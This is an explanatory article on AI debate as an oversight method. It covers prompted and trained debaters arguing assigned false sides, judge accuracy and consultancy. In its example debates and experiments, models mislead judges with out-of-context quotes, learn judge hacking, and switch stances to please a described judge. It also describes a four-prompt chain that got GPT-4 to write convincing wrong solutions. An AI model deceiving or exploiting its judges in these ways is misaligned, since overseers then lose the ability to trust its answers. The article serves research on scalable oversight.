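# Prompted and trained debaters in AI debate, and the problem of arguing an assigned false side

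## How AI debate works and three ways to make a debater

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than whoever checks their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find the answer alone can still tell which of two well-informed debaters has the better case. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for supervision methods that stay accurate as AI systems become more capable.

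In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train models. Copies of a model would debate each other many times and learn from winning and losing. Most experimenters since have skipped this training. They take an existing model, tell it which answer to defend, and see whether the judge gets the question right.

### A debate about a hike

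*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes an example debate about a story in which Eddie hopes to find uranium in the nearby hills. The question is who his neighbour Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters. In answer A, she joins Eddie on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but enjoy lunch together. In answer B, she joins him on a hike behind the college, where he teaches her all about isotopes. The answers agree on almost everything, and someone who has not read the story cannot tell which is correct.

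Two language models with access to the whole story each defended one answer. They had three rounds and up to 150 words a round. They wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's speech until the next round.

Debater A opened with lines from the hike, in which Eddie and Teena search for most of the morning, find nothing, and decide to eat their sandwiches and go home. Debater B opened with a long quotation in which Eddie explains how scientists push small pieces of ordinary elements into an atomic pile to make them radioactive. In the second round, debater A pointed out that Eddie gives this explanation over dinner, well after the hike, when Teena's mother asks him what a radioisotope is. Debater B quoted more of the explanation and called the hike an educational journey. By the third round, debater B was arguing that the timing of the explanation mattered less than Teena's continuing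 education. The human judge, who had never seen the story, concluded that the explanation belonged to the dinner scene and put 85% on answer A.

Debater B made a misleading argument by quoting a real passage out of context. The judge could not have noticed this alone, but the opponent exposed it with one line from the story. Khan and colleagues remark that a single advocate could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer.

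Software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and the judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues treat this check as a condition of their results, because without it the debater on the false side (the side whose answer is wrong according to the answer key) could make up another version of the story and the judge would not find out.

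The question comes from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset usually used in debate experiments. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and write questions with four options each. They then gave other readers 45 seconds per question to skim the text. The questions that most of these readers got wrong, about half of the total, make up the HARD subset, on which people with unlimited time score 89.1%. Readers without the time limit also marked the most tempting wrong option for each question. Debate experimenters take HARD questions and keep only the correct answer and that wrong option.

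In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, a design that later studies follow. They used only science fiction, so that general knowledge would not help, and in 91% of their debates the judge began with a confidence between 45% and 55%. Hiding the text gives the debaters an artificial advantage over the judge. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving debaters extra information in place of extra intelligence, because systems better than people at a task were hard to find in 2018, though the two may have different effects. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also ran debates on mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden. In those debates, weaker judges did little or no better than when they answered unaided.

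### Judge accuracy and win rate

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Win rate is the share on which the judge picks a given debater's answer, right or wrong. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have each pair of debaters swap sides, then average the two results. They convert win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a debater with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten debates in eleven.

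A developer can compute a debater's win rate without knowing any correct answers, so it can serve as a training signal on questions that nobody can grade. Measuring judge accuracy requires an answer key. Debate is useful for oversight only if raising the win rate also raises judge accuracy, and an experimenter can check that only on questions with known answers.

Experimenters usually measure judge accuracy in self-play, with copies of the same model on both sides, so neither side has the more capable debater. Judge accuracy is then the win rate of the copy arguing for the correct answer. With copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters, Khan and colleagues found that human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges reached 76%, compared with 48% for models that saw no debate. These results could mean that truth has a natural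 advantage in debate or that the model is bad at defending a false side, and self-play cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Consultancy, a pessimistic baseline

Michael and colleagues tested what the opponent contributes by removing it. In this setup, called consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and a judge questions the model and then decides. The consultant argues for the correct answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest.

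One of the sessions that Khan and colleagues printed is about why nobody in a small town has heard of a man named Haron Gorka. He is an interstellar visitor, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted a post-office worker and the police, none of whom knew him, and left out a character's remark about centuries spent travelling between star systems. The judge raised the possibility of a visitor from space, without success, and settled on the false name. The judge could hardly have asked for the omitted line without knowing that it existed, but an opposing debater could have quoted it in the first round.

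Michael and colleagues used human experts as debaters and consultants, and found that judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training AI assistants. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one that sounds as good, training rewards answers that sound right, whether or not they are true. Consultancy puts the judge in the position of such a rater, with a model that tries to mislead the judge half of the time.

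Real RLHF is less adverse than consultancy in two ways, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. Dishonesty in RLHF is a side effect rather than an instruction, and the model may well be right more than half the time. A judge who believed every word would score 50% in consultancy, but 90% with an adviser that was right nine times in ten. Michael and colleagues fixed the odds at one half so that the judge would start from the same uncertainty as in a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes this condition when it summarises the experiments, reporting that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues, whose judges also did better with debate, call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

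### The 2018 proposal

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their example is a photograph that both agents can see and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob claims it is a dog, and explains the green by saying that the dog is playing in grass and the rectangle covers a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further lies, which also have to fit facts that Alice can point to. Eventually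 the dispute narrows to one pixel, which she can reveal to the judge.

Irving and colleagues hoped that, if the claim holds, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone). They supported this with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Bob asks for the count in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half again, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests. This lets the judge settle a question that would take an astronomical time to work through directly. In general, they showed, optimal debate lets a judge who can do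 only quick calculations decide any problem in the class PSPACE (problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long they take).

The result holds for optimal play, which training was supposed to produce, as self-play had produced superhuman Go players. After training, a user could ask the model a question and read its answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that real judges differ from those in the analogy, since people might, for instance, believe whatever they already wanted to hear. They thought the central claim had to be tested by experiment.

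### Why experimenters assign sides

Under the 2018 rules, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign them opposing answers instead, because copies of a model often agree, which leaves nothing to judge. If experimenters pair the correct answer with one known to be wrong, they also know in advance which side is right, so they can count every verdict towards judge accuracy.

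Irving and colleagues had a further reason to assign sides in their own experiments. They argued that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to optimal play would adopt it. They tested this on handwritten digits. An honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels of an image to a simple classifier, which acted as judge. With six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the two players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. The liar was hard to beat because a search program with full access to the judge tried all nine false digits for each image, and the liar won if any of them worked.

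For debates between people, they recommended choosing at random who must lie, since both players might otherwise prefer to be honest. Today's language models pose a similar problem because developers train them to be honest. When a model is assigned the wrong answer, the outcome of the debate depends partly on how well the model defends it.

### Prompting, selecting and training

The simplest way to make a debater is to prompt a model. Khan and colleagues gave each model the rules of the game, its assigned answer, the transcript so far and a private space for thinking. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It can direct the model's existing skills at a new goal, but it adds no new ones and may not overcome habits from earlier training. Khan's and Kenton's teams both list as a limitation that their debaters had been trained with RLHF, which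 favours honesty.

In best-of-N selection, the model writes N versions of a speech, a scorer picks the most persuasive, and the judge sees only that one. Khan and colleagues used up to sixteen versions, with a scorer that, like the judge, could not read the story. Selection shifts the debater towards speeches that win, and Kenton and colleagues describe it as a proxy for training. But it can choose only among speeches the model would have written anyway. If the model produces a certain kind of argument once in a thousand attempts, sixteen attempts will almost always miss it. Selection also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model does not improve from one debate to the next.

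Training a debater changes its weights. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on existing debate transcripts. They then had it write pairs of speeches for the same side of the same question, had a judge model rate its confidence in that side after each speech, and adjusted the weights to make the more convincing speech more likely. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses the verdicts of a fixed, weak judge to train a stronger model.

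Repeated updates of this kind can lead a model to make arguments it almost never produced before, and can reduce its reluctance to defend falsehoods. Because the reward is the judge's vote, training also strengthens whatever wins votes, honest or not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes recent work in which reinforcement learning with a weaker judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate. The debaters also learned judge hacking, which means winning the vote by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. How to prevent this is still an open problem.

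Assigning debaters a side and training them are separate choices. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) quotes a research plan in which debaters defend assigned answers and also learn how best to convince the judge. But the judge accuracies of 88% and 76% that Khan and colleagues reported come from prompted debaters with an added selection step, and the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged. It is therefore unclear how well results from prompted debaters predict results from debaters trained to win. Training might make the debater on the false side a much better liar, in which case the prompted figures overstate how well debate works. It might equally strengthen the debater on the correct side, whose weak arguments were the most common cause of the human judges' mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates.

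## What it means to argue a false side

Calling the debater on the false side a liar assumes that it knows its answer is wrong. Most experimenters have not checked this, because they assign the wrong option without recording what the debater would have answered if asked. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, objected that this reduces lying to defending an incorrect answer. A debater that sincerely believed a wrong answer might argue for it as effectively as its opponent argued for the right one, and debate would then lose the advantage it is supposed to give to honesty.

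"Arguing a false side" can therefore mean that the answer is wrong according to the answer key, that the debater believes it is wrong, or that the debater would have chosen the other answer and defends this one only because the experimenter assigned it. With a capable model and an easy question, all three are usually true at once, but on harder questions some can be true without the others.

What counts as a language model's belief is disputed. In debate experiments, the working definition is the answer a model consistently gives when someone asks it directly and it has nobody to persuade.

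### Four combinations of key and belief

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a question that shows how answer key and belief combine. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day. On which day is it half the size it will be on day 10? The correct answer is day 9, and the tempting wrong answer is day 5.

| | The debater believes the answer it defends | The debater believes the other answer |
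|---|---|---|
| The defended answer is right by the key | Defends day 9, believes day 9: honest and correct | Defends day 9, believes day 5: lying, although day 9 is true |
| The defended answer is wrong by the key | Defends day 5, believes day 5: mistaken, not lying | Defends day 5, believes day 9: lying |

Carro and colleagues adopt a definition on which a speaker lies by asserting what it believes to be false, so both debaters in the right-hand column are lying. John Turri argued in 2021 that a lie must also be objectively false, which would make only the debater in the bottom right cell a liar. The definition based on belief is more useful for predicting how a debater will perform, because a debater has no access to the answer key and any reluctance it shows must come from its own view of the question.

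Arguing a false side in a debate differs from ordinary lying because the judge knows that one debater may have been told to defend a wrong answer, much as a jury knows that a barrister speaks for a client. This makes the lie less objectionable, but the debater is still trying to convince the judge of a claim that the debater does not accept.

The table leaves out assignment because a debater can end up in any of the four cells whether or not its side was assigned. A debater assigned a side at random gets the answer it would have chosen about half the time. A debater that chooses its own side may pick an answer it does not believe if it thinks the judge will like that answer better.

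A debater can also defend a false answer without making false statements. In the debate about the hike, debater B supported the wrong answer with a real quotation taken out of context. This seems to be rare when nobody checks the quotations. Jones and colleagues had a model label 3,563 conversations in which a person or a language model tried to persuade someone of an assigned answer. The language models made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they argued for the wrong answer, and in 7% where they argued for the right one. A persuader, human or model, used misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 conversations, though the human coders agreed poorly about what counted as misleading.

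### Cases that strain the definitions

A debater may sincerely believe a false answer. Jones and colleagues have data on this because the human persuaders in their last experiment answered every question before they received a side. Each persuader then chatted with another participant for up to five minutes. In the final conversation, the persuader always had to argue against the other participant's answer.

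Persuaders defending a wrong answer succeeded 43% of the time when they had given that answer themselves and 26% when they had not, as one would expect if disbelief handicaps a speaker. The pattern reversed for right answers. Persuaders succeeded 56% of the time when they had answered the question correctly themselves and 74% when they had got it wrong. Across all final conversations, people were about as persuasive for their own answer (50%) as against it (48%).

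The 74% is the odd figure. Persuaders who had first got the question wrong had made the same mistake as the participants they were talking to, and may have known how to correct it. Or the assignment may have shown some of these persuaders that they had been wrong, so they were no longer arguing against their beliefs. All four percentages are rough, because each comes from only about thirty of the 123 final conversations with human persuaders.

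Beliefs can also change after the assignment. *Polarized Speech* (Kish, 2022) describes a study in which competitive debaters, randomly assigned to sides, persuaded themselves that their side was better even when it went against their personal beliefs. A chart from the study, reproduced by the American Economic Association, shows that the two groups were equally likely to believe a factual claim relevant to the motion before they knew their sides. Fifteen minutes into preparation, those arguing for the motion were more convinced of the claim. It is unknown whether a language model's private thinking before a speech has a similar effect. A test of the model's beliefs in a separate conversation would miss any such change.

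Some questions have no answer key. In one scenario from Carro and colleagues, the model plays a high-school teacher who sees a student cheating in an exam and must decide whether to ignore it. The student has had a hard time and needs to pass to move up a class. Here the two rows of the table merge into one. A debater can still lie, by arguing for leniency when it would report the student, but nobody can say whether the judge's verdict was correct.

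Both options may be partly wrong. Suppose the sourdough question offered only day 5 and day 8. The answer key would have to count day 8 as correct because it is closer to the right answer. A model that had worked out that the answer was day 9 would believe neither option, so it would mislead the judge whichever one it defended. Yet the experimenter would record the debater defending day 8 as arguing for the truth. Experimenters would do better to ask the model which option it considers closer and treat that as its side.

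Carro's group also noted in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debaters trained to be truthful might drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. They therefore required each debater to follow a consistent general story. For the topic of supersonic aircraft, for example, the false story is that such aircraft never existed, and a debater defending a false detail about American policy in the 1970s has to argue in line with that story. The rule keeps the two sides distinct, but it also commits the debater on the false side to a much larger falsehood than the one in the question.

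Finally, a debater may not have worked out the answer before it speaks. A model given a long calculation and told to defend one of two results can start writing a case before it has any view about which is right. It then argues without regard to whether its answer is true, so it is neither lying nor sincere. An experimenter could detect this by asking the model the same question several times before the debate and seeing whether its answer changes.

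### Measuring beliefs before the debate

Carro and colleagues did this, and removed the questions on which the models had no settled view. They collected 300 subjective questions: 200 moral choices and 50 moral dilemmas from two existing datasets, and 50 contentious questions from a third, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The four models were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Each model answered every question five times, taking a clear stance in at most 50 words as instructed, and the researchers counted its most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and asked again. If any model changed its answer, they discarded the question, which left 145.

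They also used entropy to measure how much each model's answers varied when questions were repeated. Entropy is zero when a model always answers the same way, and with two stances and a third category for refusals it can reach log 3, or about 1.10. The averages ranged from 0.0106 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.0207 for o3, so all four models were very stable. Their answers also followed a pattern. For example, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted.

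A stable answer is still weak evidence of belief, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. Training could have taught the models to give particular replies to moral questions, and the instruction to avoid neutrality would have made a model with no stance take one.

### Choosing a side to please the judge

The next step tested whether a model would defend its belief if it were free to choose. Carro and colleagues told each model to persuade a judge, whom they deliberately described as having views that clashed with the model's own. For instance, a model that put duty ahead of retribution faced a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. Each model then chose which stance to defend.

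The models often switched to the stance that the described judge would favour. When asked again without a description of the judge, they rarely moved from their measured beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

In open debate, a debater defends the answer it would itself give. Carro and colleagues warn against inferring that the debater believes this answer, because a model trying to win has reasons to choose a side it does not believe.

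### More persuasive when arguing their beliefs

Each side had three turns, with a limit of about 200 words a turn. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, which had instructions to be objective and did not play the judge described to the debaters. Under the rules, winning was the debaters' main objective, and they could not concede.

Carro and colleagues ran every pairing of the four models in two formats. In simultaneous debate, the format used in the hike example, each model argued both stances. In sequential debate, the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's argument within the same round. This gave the second speaker a significant advantage in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the group dropped the sequential format in its later work.

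In simultaneous debates, o3 won 69% of the time against GPT-4o, 61% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Elo ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini. Under the Elo formula, the 199-point gap between o3 and Gemini corresponds to a win rate of about 76% for o3, close to the observed 80%. Ratings from sequential debates were similar, except that GPT-4o fell slightly below Gemini.

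The researchers then gave each model two ratings, one for arguing for its measured belief and one for arguing against it. Every model had a higher rating when it argued for its belief. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had almost the same rating when they argued for their beliefs, and o3 had the higher overall rating because Claude's rating fell further when it argued against its own. Stronger debaters did not generally have smaller gaps between the two ratings, since the gap was small for both o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini, one of the weakest. Models also won more often in consultancy when they argued for their beliefs.

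Carro and colleagues conclude that the result supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same stance on a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts in simultaneous debates and 85.9% in sequential ones, regardless of which models were arguing and which side each had. Carro and colleagues also suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

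Suppose all four debaters and the judge think that a personal trainer should not exaggerate their qualifications. The debater arguing for honesty then argues for its belief and wins, while its opponent argues against its belief and loses. The ratings would show a large benefit from belief even if both argued equally well. Swapping sides does not fix this, because whichever model takes the unpopular stance is still arguing against its belief. The paraphrase test may have made this worse by keeping only questions on which all four models had firm views, since those questions probably have answers that seem obvious.

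A cleaner test would use questions on which two models firmly disagree. Both models would defend the same stance against the same opponent, though only one would believe it. If that model won more often, the judge's preference for the stance could not explain the difference.

### Better arguments for the side they reject

Carro and colleagues also compared the quality of individual arguments. They gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that a single model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the model's belief for clarity, relevance and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It picked the argument against the model's belief as the less attacking one only 46.4% of the time, so models attacked slightly more when they argued against their beliefs.

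The models lost more often with arguments that another model rated as better. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying is mentally demanding and that human liars tend to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which readers may mistake for quality. They are unsure whether this applies to AI systems, and a 200-word limit leaves little room for elaboration.

The judge's prior beliefs offer a simpler explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to decide which stance was right, whereas GPT-5-chat had to rate one quality of an argument at a time. Like a lawyer with a weak case, a model defending an unpopular stance may need more evidence and a more careful argument, and it can still lose because the judge thinks the stance is wrong.

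The comparison also took single arguments out of their debates, so GPT-5-chat did not see the opponent's answers. An argument may look well supported until it is answered. If that explains the result, it favours debate, because the exchange exposed weaknesses that a reader of one speech would miss. But the two evaluators were different models with different instructions, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to rate the single arguments would be a first step towards finding out.

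In the prompts they print, Carro and colleagues tell the debaters to persuade a judge with a particular character, such as a vindictive one, but the judge that read the debates was Haiku, which was neutral. Appeals to revenge might suit the vindictive character and fail with Haiku. Since the researchers designed the character to favour the stance that the model rejected, this mismatch would mostly weaken the arguments against the model's belief.

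Because the questions were subjective, the researchers could study belief without any effect from the answer key, but they could not measure judge accuracy. They also cannot say whether a model that argues less well against its moral opinions would argue less well against a fact it had read in a story. Carro and colleagues list the use of a single model judge, with a small knowledge gap between it and the debaters, among the study's limitations.

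### Why sincere mistakes matter for oversight

A debater that believes its wrong answer has no reason to hold back, even after honesty training. If it wins, it has shown that it can be convincing while wrong, which is a serious problem for the judge but is not evidence of how well the debater lies.

Carro's group tested a similar case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, with judges instead of debaters. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief, then put them in panels of three to discuss a debate they had read. A judge outnumbered two to one gave up the correct answer in 25.8% of cases, but gave up a wrong answer for the correct one in only 17.7%. In panels made up of different models, the pattern reversed, and the figures were 18.7% and 25.8% respectively. The paper suggests that the first result could challenge the claim that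 lying is harder than refuting a lie. But if the instructions gave these judges anything like a belief, they were not lying by the definition the group used in 2025. The result is better evidence that a sincere error can survive discussion.

Averages over all questions can hide this. Suppose a model answers 85 out of 100 questions correctly by itself, and 80% of the time the judge sides with whichever debater believes its own answer, regardless of the truth. On the 85 questions, the believer has the correct answer, and the judge gets 68 right. On the other 15, the believer has the wrong answer, and the judge gets 3 right. Judge accuracy is 71% overall, but only 20% on the questions where the model is mistaken, which are where an overseer most needs help.

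An experimenter can check for this by asking the debater for its own answer before assigning a side, then reporting judge accuracy separately for the questions it got right and wrong. The judge cannot be relied on to tell a mistaken debater from one instructed to mislead. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, a language model that could have answered the questions correctly was instructed to mislead participants. It argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and participants learned after each that it had been wrong. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that the model had made errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The averages were 5.7 and 5.9, so participants found an honest mistake almost as likely as instructed deception.

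## How prompted debaters fail when assigned the false side

Unlike a sincerely mistaken debater, a debater that has worked out the right answer but must defend the wrong one has to hide this from the judge, and prompted models often hide it badly.

Here is an invented question in the style of abstract algebra, the branch of mathematics that studies systems such as arithmetic on a clock face. A clock has six hours, numbered 0 to 5, and its hand starts at 0 and moves two hours at a time. After how many moves does the hand first return to 0? The answer is three, because the hand goes to 2, then 4, then 0. If the experimenter tells the debater to defend six, there are four common ways to do it badly.

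| Failure | What a debater defending "six" might write |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't argue for six, because that would mislead the judge. |
| Concession | Having read my opponent's case, I agree that the answer is three. |
| Self-defeating argument | The hand is at 0 after six moves, so the answer is six, although it also reaches 0 after three. |
| Thin argument | The answer is six. Careful analysis supports six, and my opponent gives no good reason to doubt it. |

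A capable liar would write that six moves of two hours make twelve hours, which is exactly two turns of the clock, and would leave out the word "first". Every statement in that argument is true, and a judge who had not worked through the problem might well accept it.

A concession is an extreme form of self-defeating argument, since the debater admits outright that its side is false instead of only hinting at it. Software can search for phrases like "I concede" or "my opponent is right", but someone usually has to read the speech to notice a hint. A thin argument is even harder to catch because it breaks no instruction.

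### How often each failure occurs

Reliable rates for these failures are scarce. The only refusals Khan and colleagues mention are from Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, which occasionally declined on ethical grounds to revise an argument. They used the unrevised argument instead, so the debate continued and the refusal did not appear in the results.

They write that their debaters and consultants "will often concede when arguing for the incorrect answer". They report how changes to the prompts affected concessions, but give no overall rate. Rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Concessions also became more common when a second model criticised a draft speech and the debater then rewrote it. Small edits to the prompts for this version could affect another 2–3% of questions, especially in consultancy.

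The critic could ask for something impossible, such as a quotation that would prove a false answer, and a debater that took the request seriously might give up. Khan's team reduced the problem by repeating the assigned answer, telling the debater not to concede, allowing it to ignore suggestions that would weaken its case, and telling the critic to help with the assigned side. They also found that debaters on the false side were more likely to mention the critique in their speeches, so they discarded any draft containing the word "critique". With Claude 2.1, it helped to insert a message, written as if by the model, accepting the assigned answer.

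Self-defeating arguments were rare on QuALITY, where a long story usually contains some quotation that seems to support the tempting wrong option. They were much more common on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. There the debater had to construct a proof of something false, and it often conceded or pointed out the error in its own solution. Khan and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the prompts, but failed. They recommend QuALITY partly because models can argue for either side of its questions, so the low rate on QuALITY is partly a result of how researchers chose the dataset.

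Thin arguments have been measured better, though the measurements cover both sides rather than the false side alone. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 debate in 2023, the two debaters together quoted an average of 127 characters of new text per round, out of a possible 500, while human debaters quoted 362. About 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated how well debaters answered their opponents on a five-point scale, and GPT-4 scored 1.6 while people scored 2.5.

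A debater can also argue weakly because it knows too little. Khan and colleagues tried debates on GPQA, graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. They report, without giving figures, that the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case. Reluctance to lie cannot explain this, because it would not weaken the debater assigned the correct side.

### Why concessions make debate look better than it is

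A concession usually tells the judge which answer is correct. Suppose the judge is right in 70% of debates where both sides try to win, and the debater on the false side concedes in 20% of all debates. If the judge always believes a concession, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. An experimenter who did not read the transcripts would wrongly attribute the extra six percentage points to debate.

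Khan and colleagues point out that if a model concedes every time it is on the wrong side, judge accuracy is 100%, yet the method is useless on questions where nobody has an answer key and the model does not know the answer. They therefore advise experimenters to optimise debaters for persuasiveness ratings averaged over both sides, not for judge accuracy. Rewarding accuracy during development would favour prompts that lead to more concessions.

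A debater also concedes based on what it believes, so when the model is wrong about a question, the debater assigned the correct side is the one likely to give up. The judge then learns little more from the debate than from asking the model directly.

### Four prompts that nearly removed the problem

A student project for an AI safety course in spring 2024 tried to apply Khan and colleagues' method to the abstract algebra questions in MMLU. It aimed to test whether truth would still win if the debaters were actively deceptive, but could not because the debaters revealed their deception too often. GPT-4 made self-defeating arguments by default, even when instructed not to depart from its assigned answer.

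The student replaced the single instruction with four prompts in sequence. The model first answered the question as well as it could. It then received the wrong answer, labelled as incorrect, and had to suggest mistakes that could lead to it. Next it chose one of these mistakes and described in detail how the mistake would produce that answer. Finally it wrote out the whole incorrect solution in the way a confident student would.

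On the clock question, the model might list "counted a later return to 0 instead of the first" among the possible mistakes, choose it, and write a solution that ends at six without mentioning three. According to the write-up, which gives no percentages, this method removed self-defeating arguments almost completely.

The result shows that GPT-4 could write a convincing wrong solution, at least for this kind of problem, so its earlier failures did not come simply from a lack of ability. But the student only read the solutions and did not test them in full debates. In a debate, the model would have to keep the error hidden even after an opponent pointed to it, which is harder than writing a convincing solution.

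The chain would also be hard to use for oversight, because its second prompt tells the model that the answer is wrong, so someone has to know already which answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues advise against telling debaters this, both for that reason and because they expect a model to undermine itself more when it knows it is defending a wrong answer. In the student project, the model undermined itself less when it was told, perhaps because the prompts asked for a plausible mistake and never for an attempt to fool a judge.

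The project's judge, GPT-3.5, was also sensitive to wording. Its score fell from seven out of eight to two out of eight when the student changed "think about" to "think thoroughly through" in its prompt. With so few questions and such a sensitive judge, the early debate results provide little evidence about deception.

### Candidate causes and how to separate them

Both Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues suspect that training for honesty is part of the cause. One test is to compare an ordinary model with a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions but not trained to be honest or avoid harm. Khan's team expected helpful-only models to make better debaters on exam questions but did not try them. An easier test is to have a model argue for the same false claim for a different purpose. If it writes a strong case for "six" as an example of a common mistake but a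 feeble one in a debate, it has the skill and is not using it in the debate. The student project came close to this test, but its four prompts also gave the model more steps in which to reason, so either change could explain the improvement.

Another possibility is that knowing the right answer makes it harder to argue for a wrong one. The true solution is the easiest for the model to write, so parts of it may end up in the false one. If so, concessions should depend on the answer the model gave on its own before the debate. The debater on the false side should concede mainly on questions the model got right, and the debater on the correct side mainly on questions it got wrong. Honesty training would produce the same pattern, because a model trained to be honest objects only to claims it thinks are false. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the comparison with a helpful-only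 model. If that model still revealed parts of the true solution while trying its best to hide them, honesty training could not be the whole explanation.

Prompted debaters also have no practice at the role. Lack of practice should show up on both sides as repeated quotations and failures to answer the opponent, and it partly does. Khan and colleagues examined the debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the debater on the correct side chose quotations poorly, and in 26% that debater did not deal adequately with its opponent's arguments. These debaters had no reason to be reluctant, since they were arguing for the true answer. If lack of practice were the only problem, training a model on the true side should also help it on the false side, which an experiment could test.

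Finally, the model may not reason enough before it speaks. Khan and colleagues found that a private space for thinking greatly improved the ratings of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, and was the most useful prompt change for GPT-4-Turbo. These ratings average over both sides, so they do not show whether thinking helps debaters more on the false side than on the true side. Varying the amount of thinking and recording the win rate for each side would settle this. More thinking could also hurt on difficult questions, because a model that starts writing with no view might discover halfway through that its side is wrong and concede, where a model that thought less would have kept arguing.

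### Debaters with practice

Human debaters can show what arguing a false side looks like without some of these handicaps. Michael and colleagues recruited nineteen people, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning.

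Debaters had an incentive to try hard on the false side. Their scores depended on the final probability the judge gave their answer, and a separate leaderboard ranked people arguing for wrong answers. Everyone learned the correct answer after each debate, so they could adjust their tactics.

The team collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants in some of them, but the judges were always human. Judge accuracy in each condition was as follows.

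| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debaters and consultants | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

When humans argued, judges were significantly more accurate in debate than in consultancy, where there is no opponent (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, there was no difference between the two. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, but the results show how debaters that argue poorly for false answers can distort an experiment.

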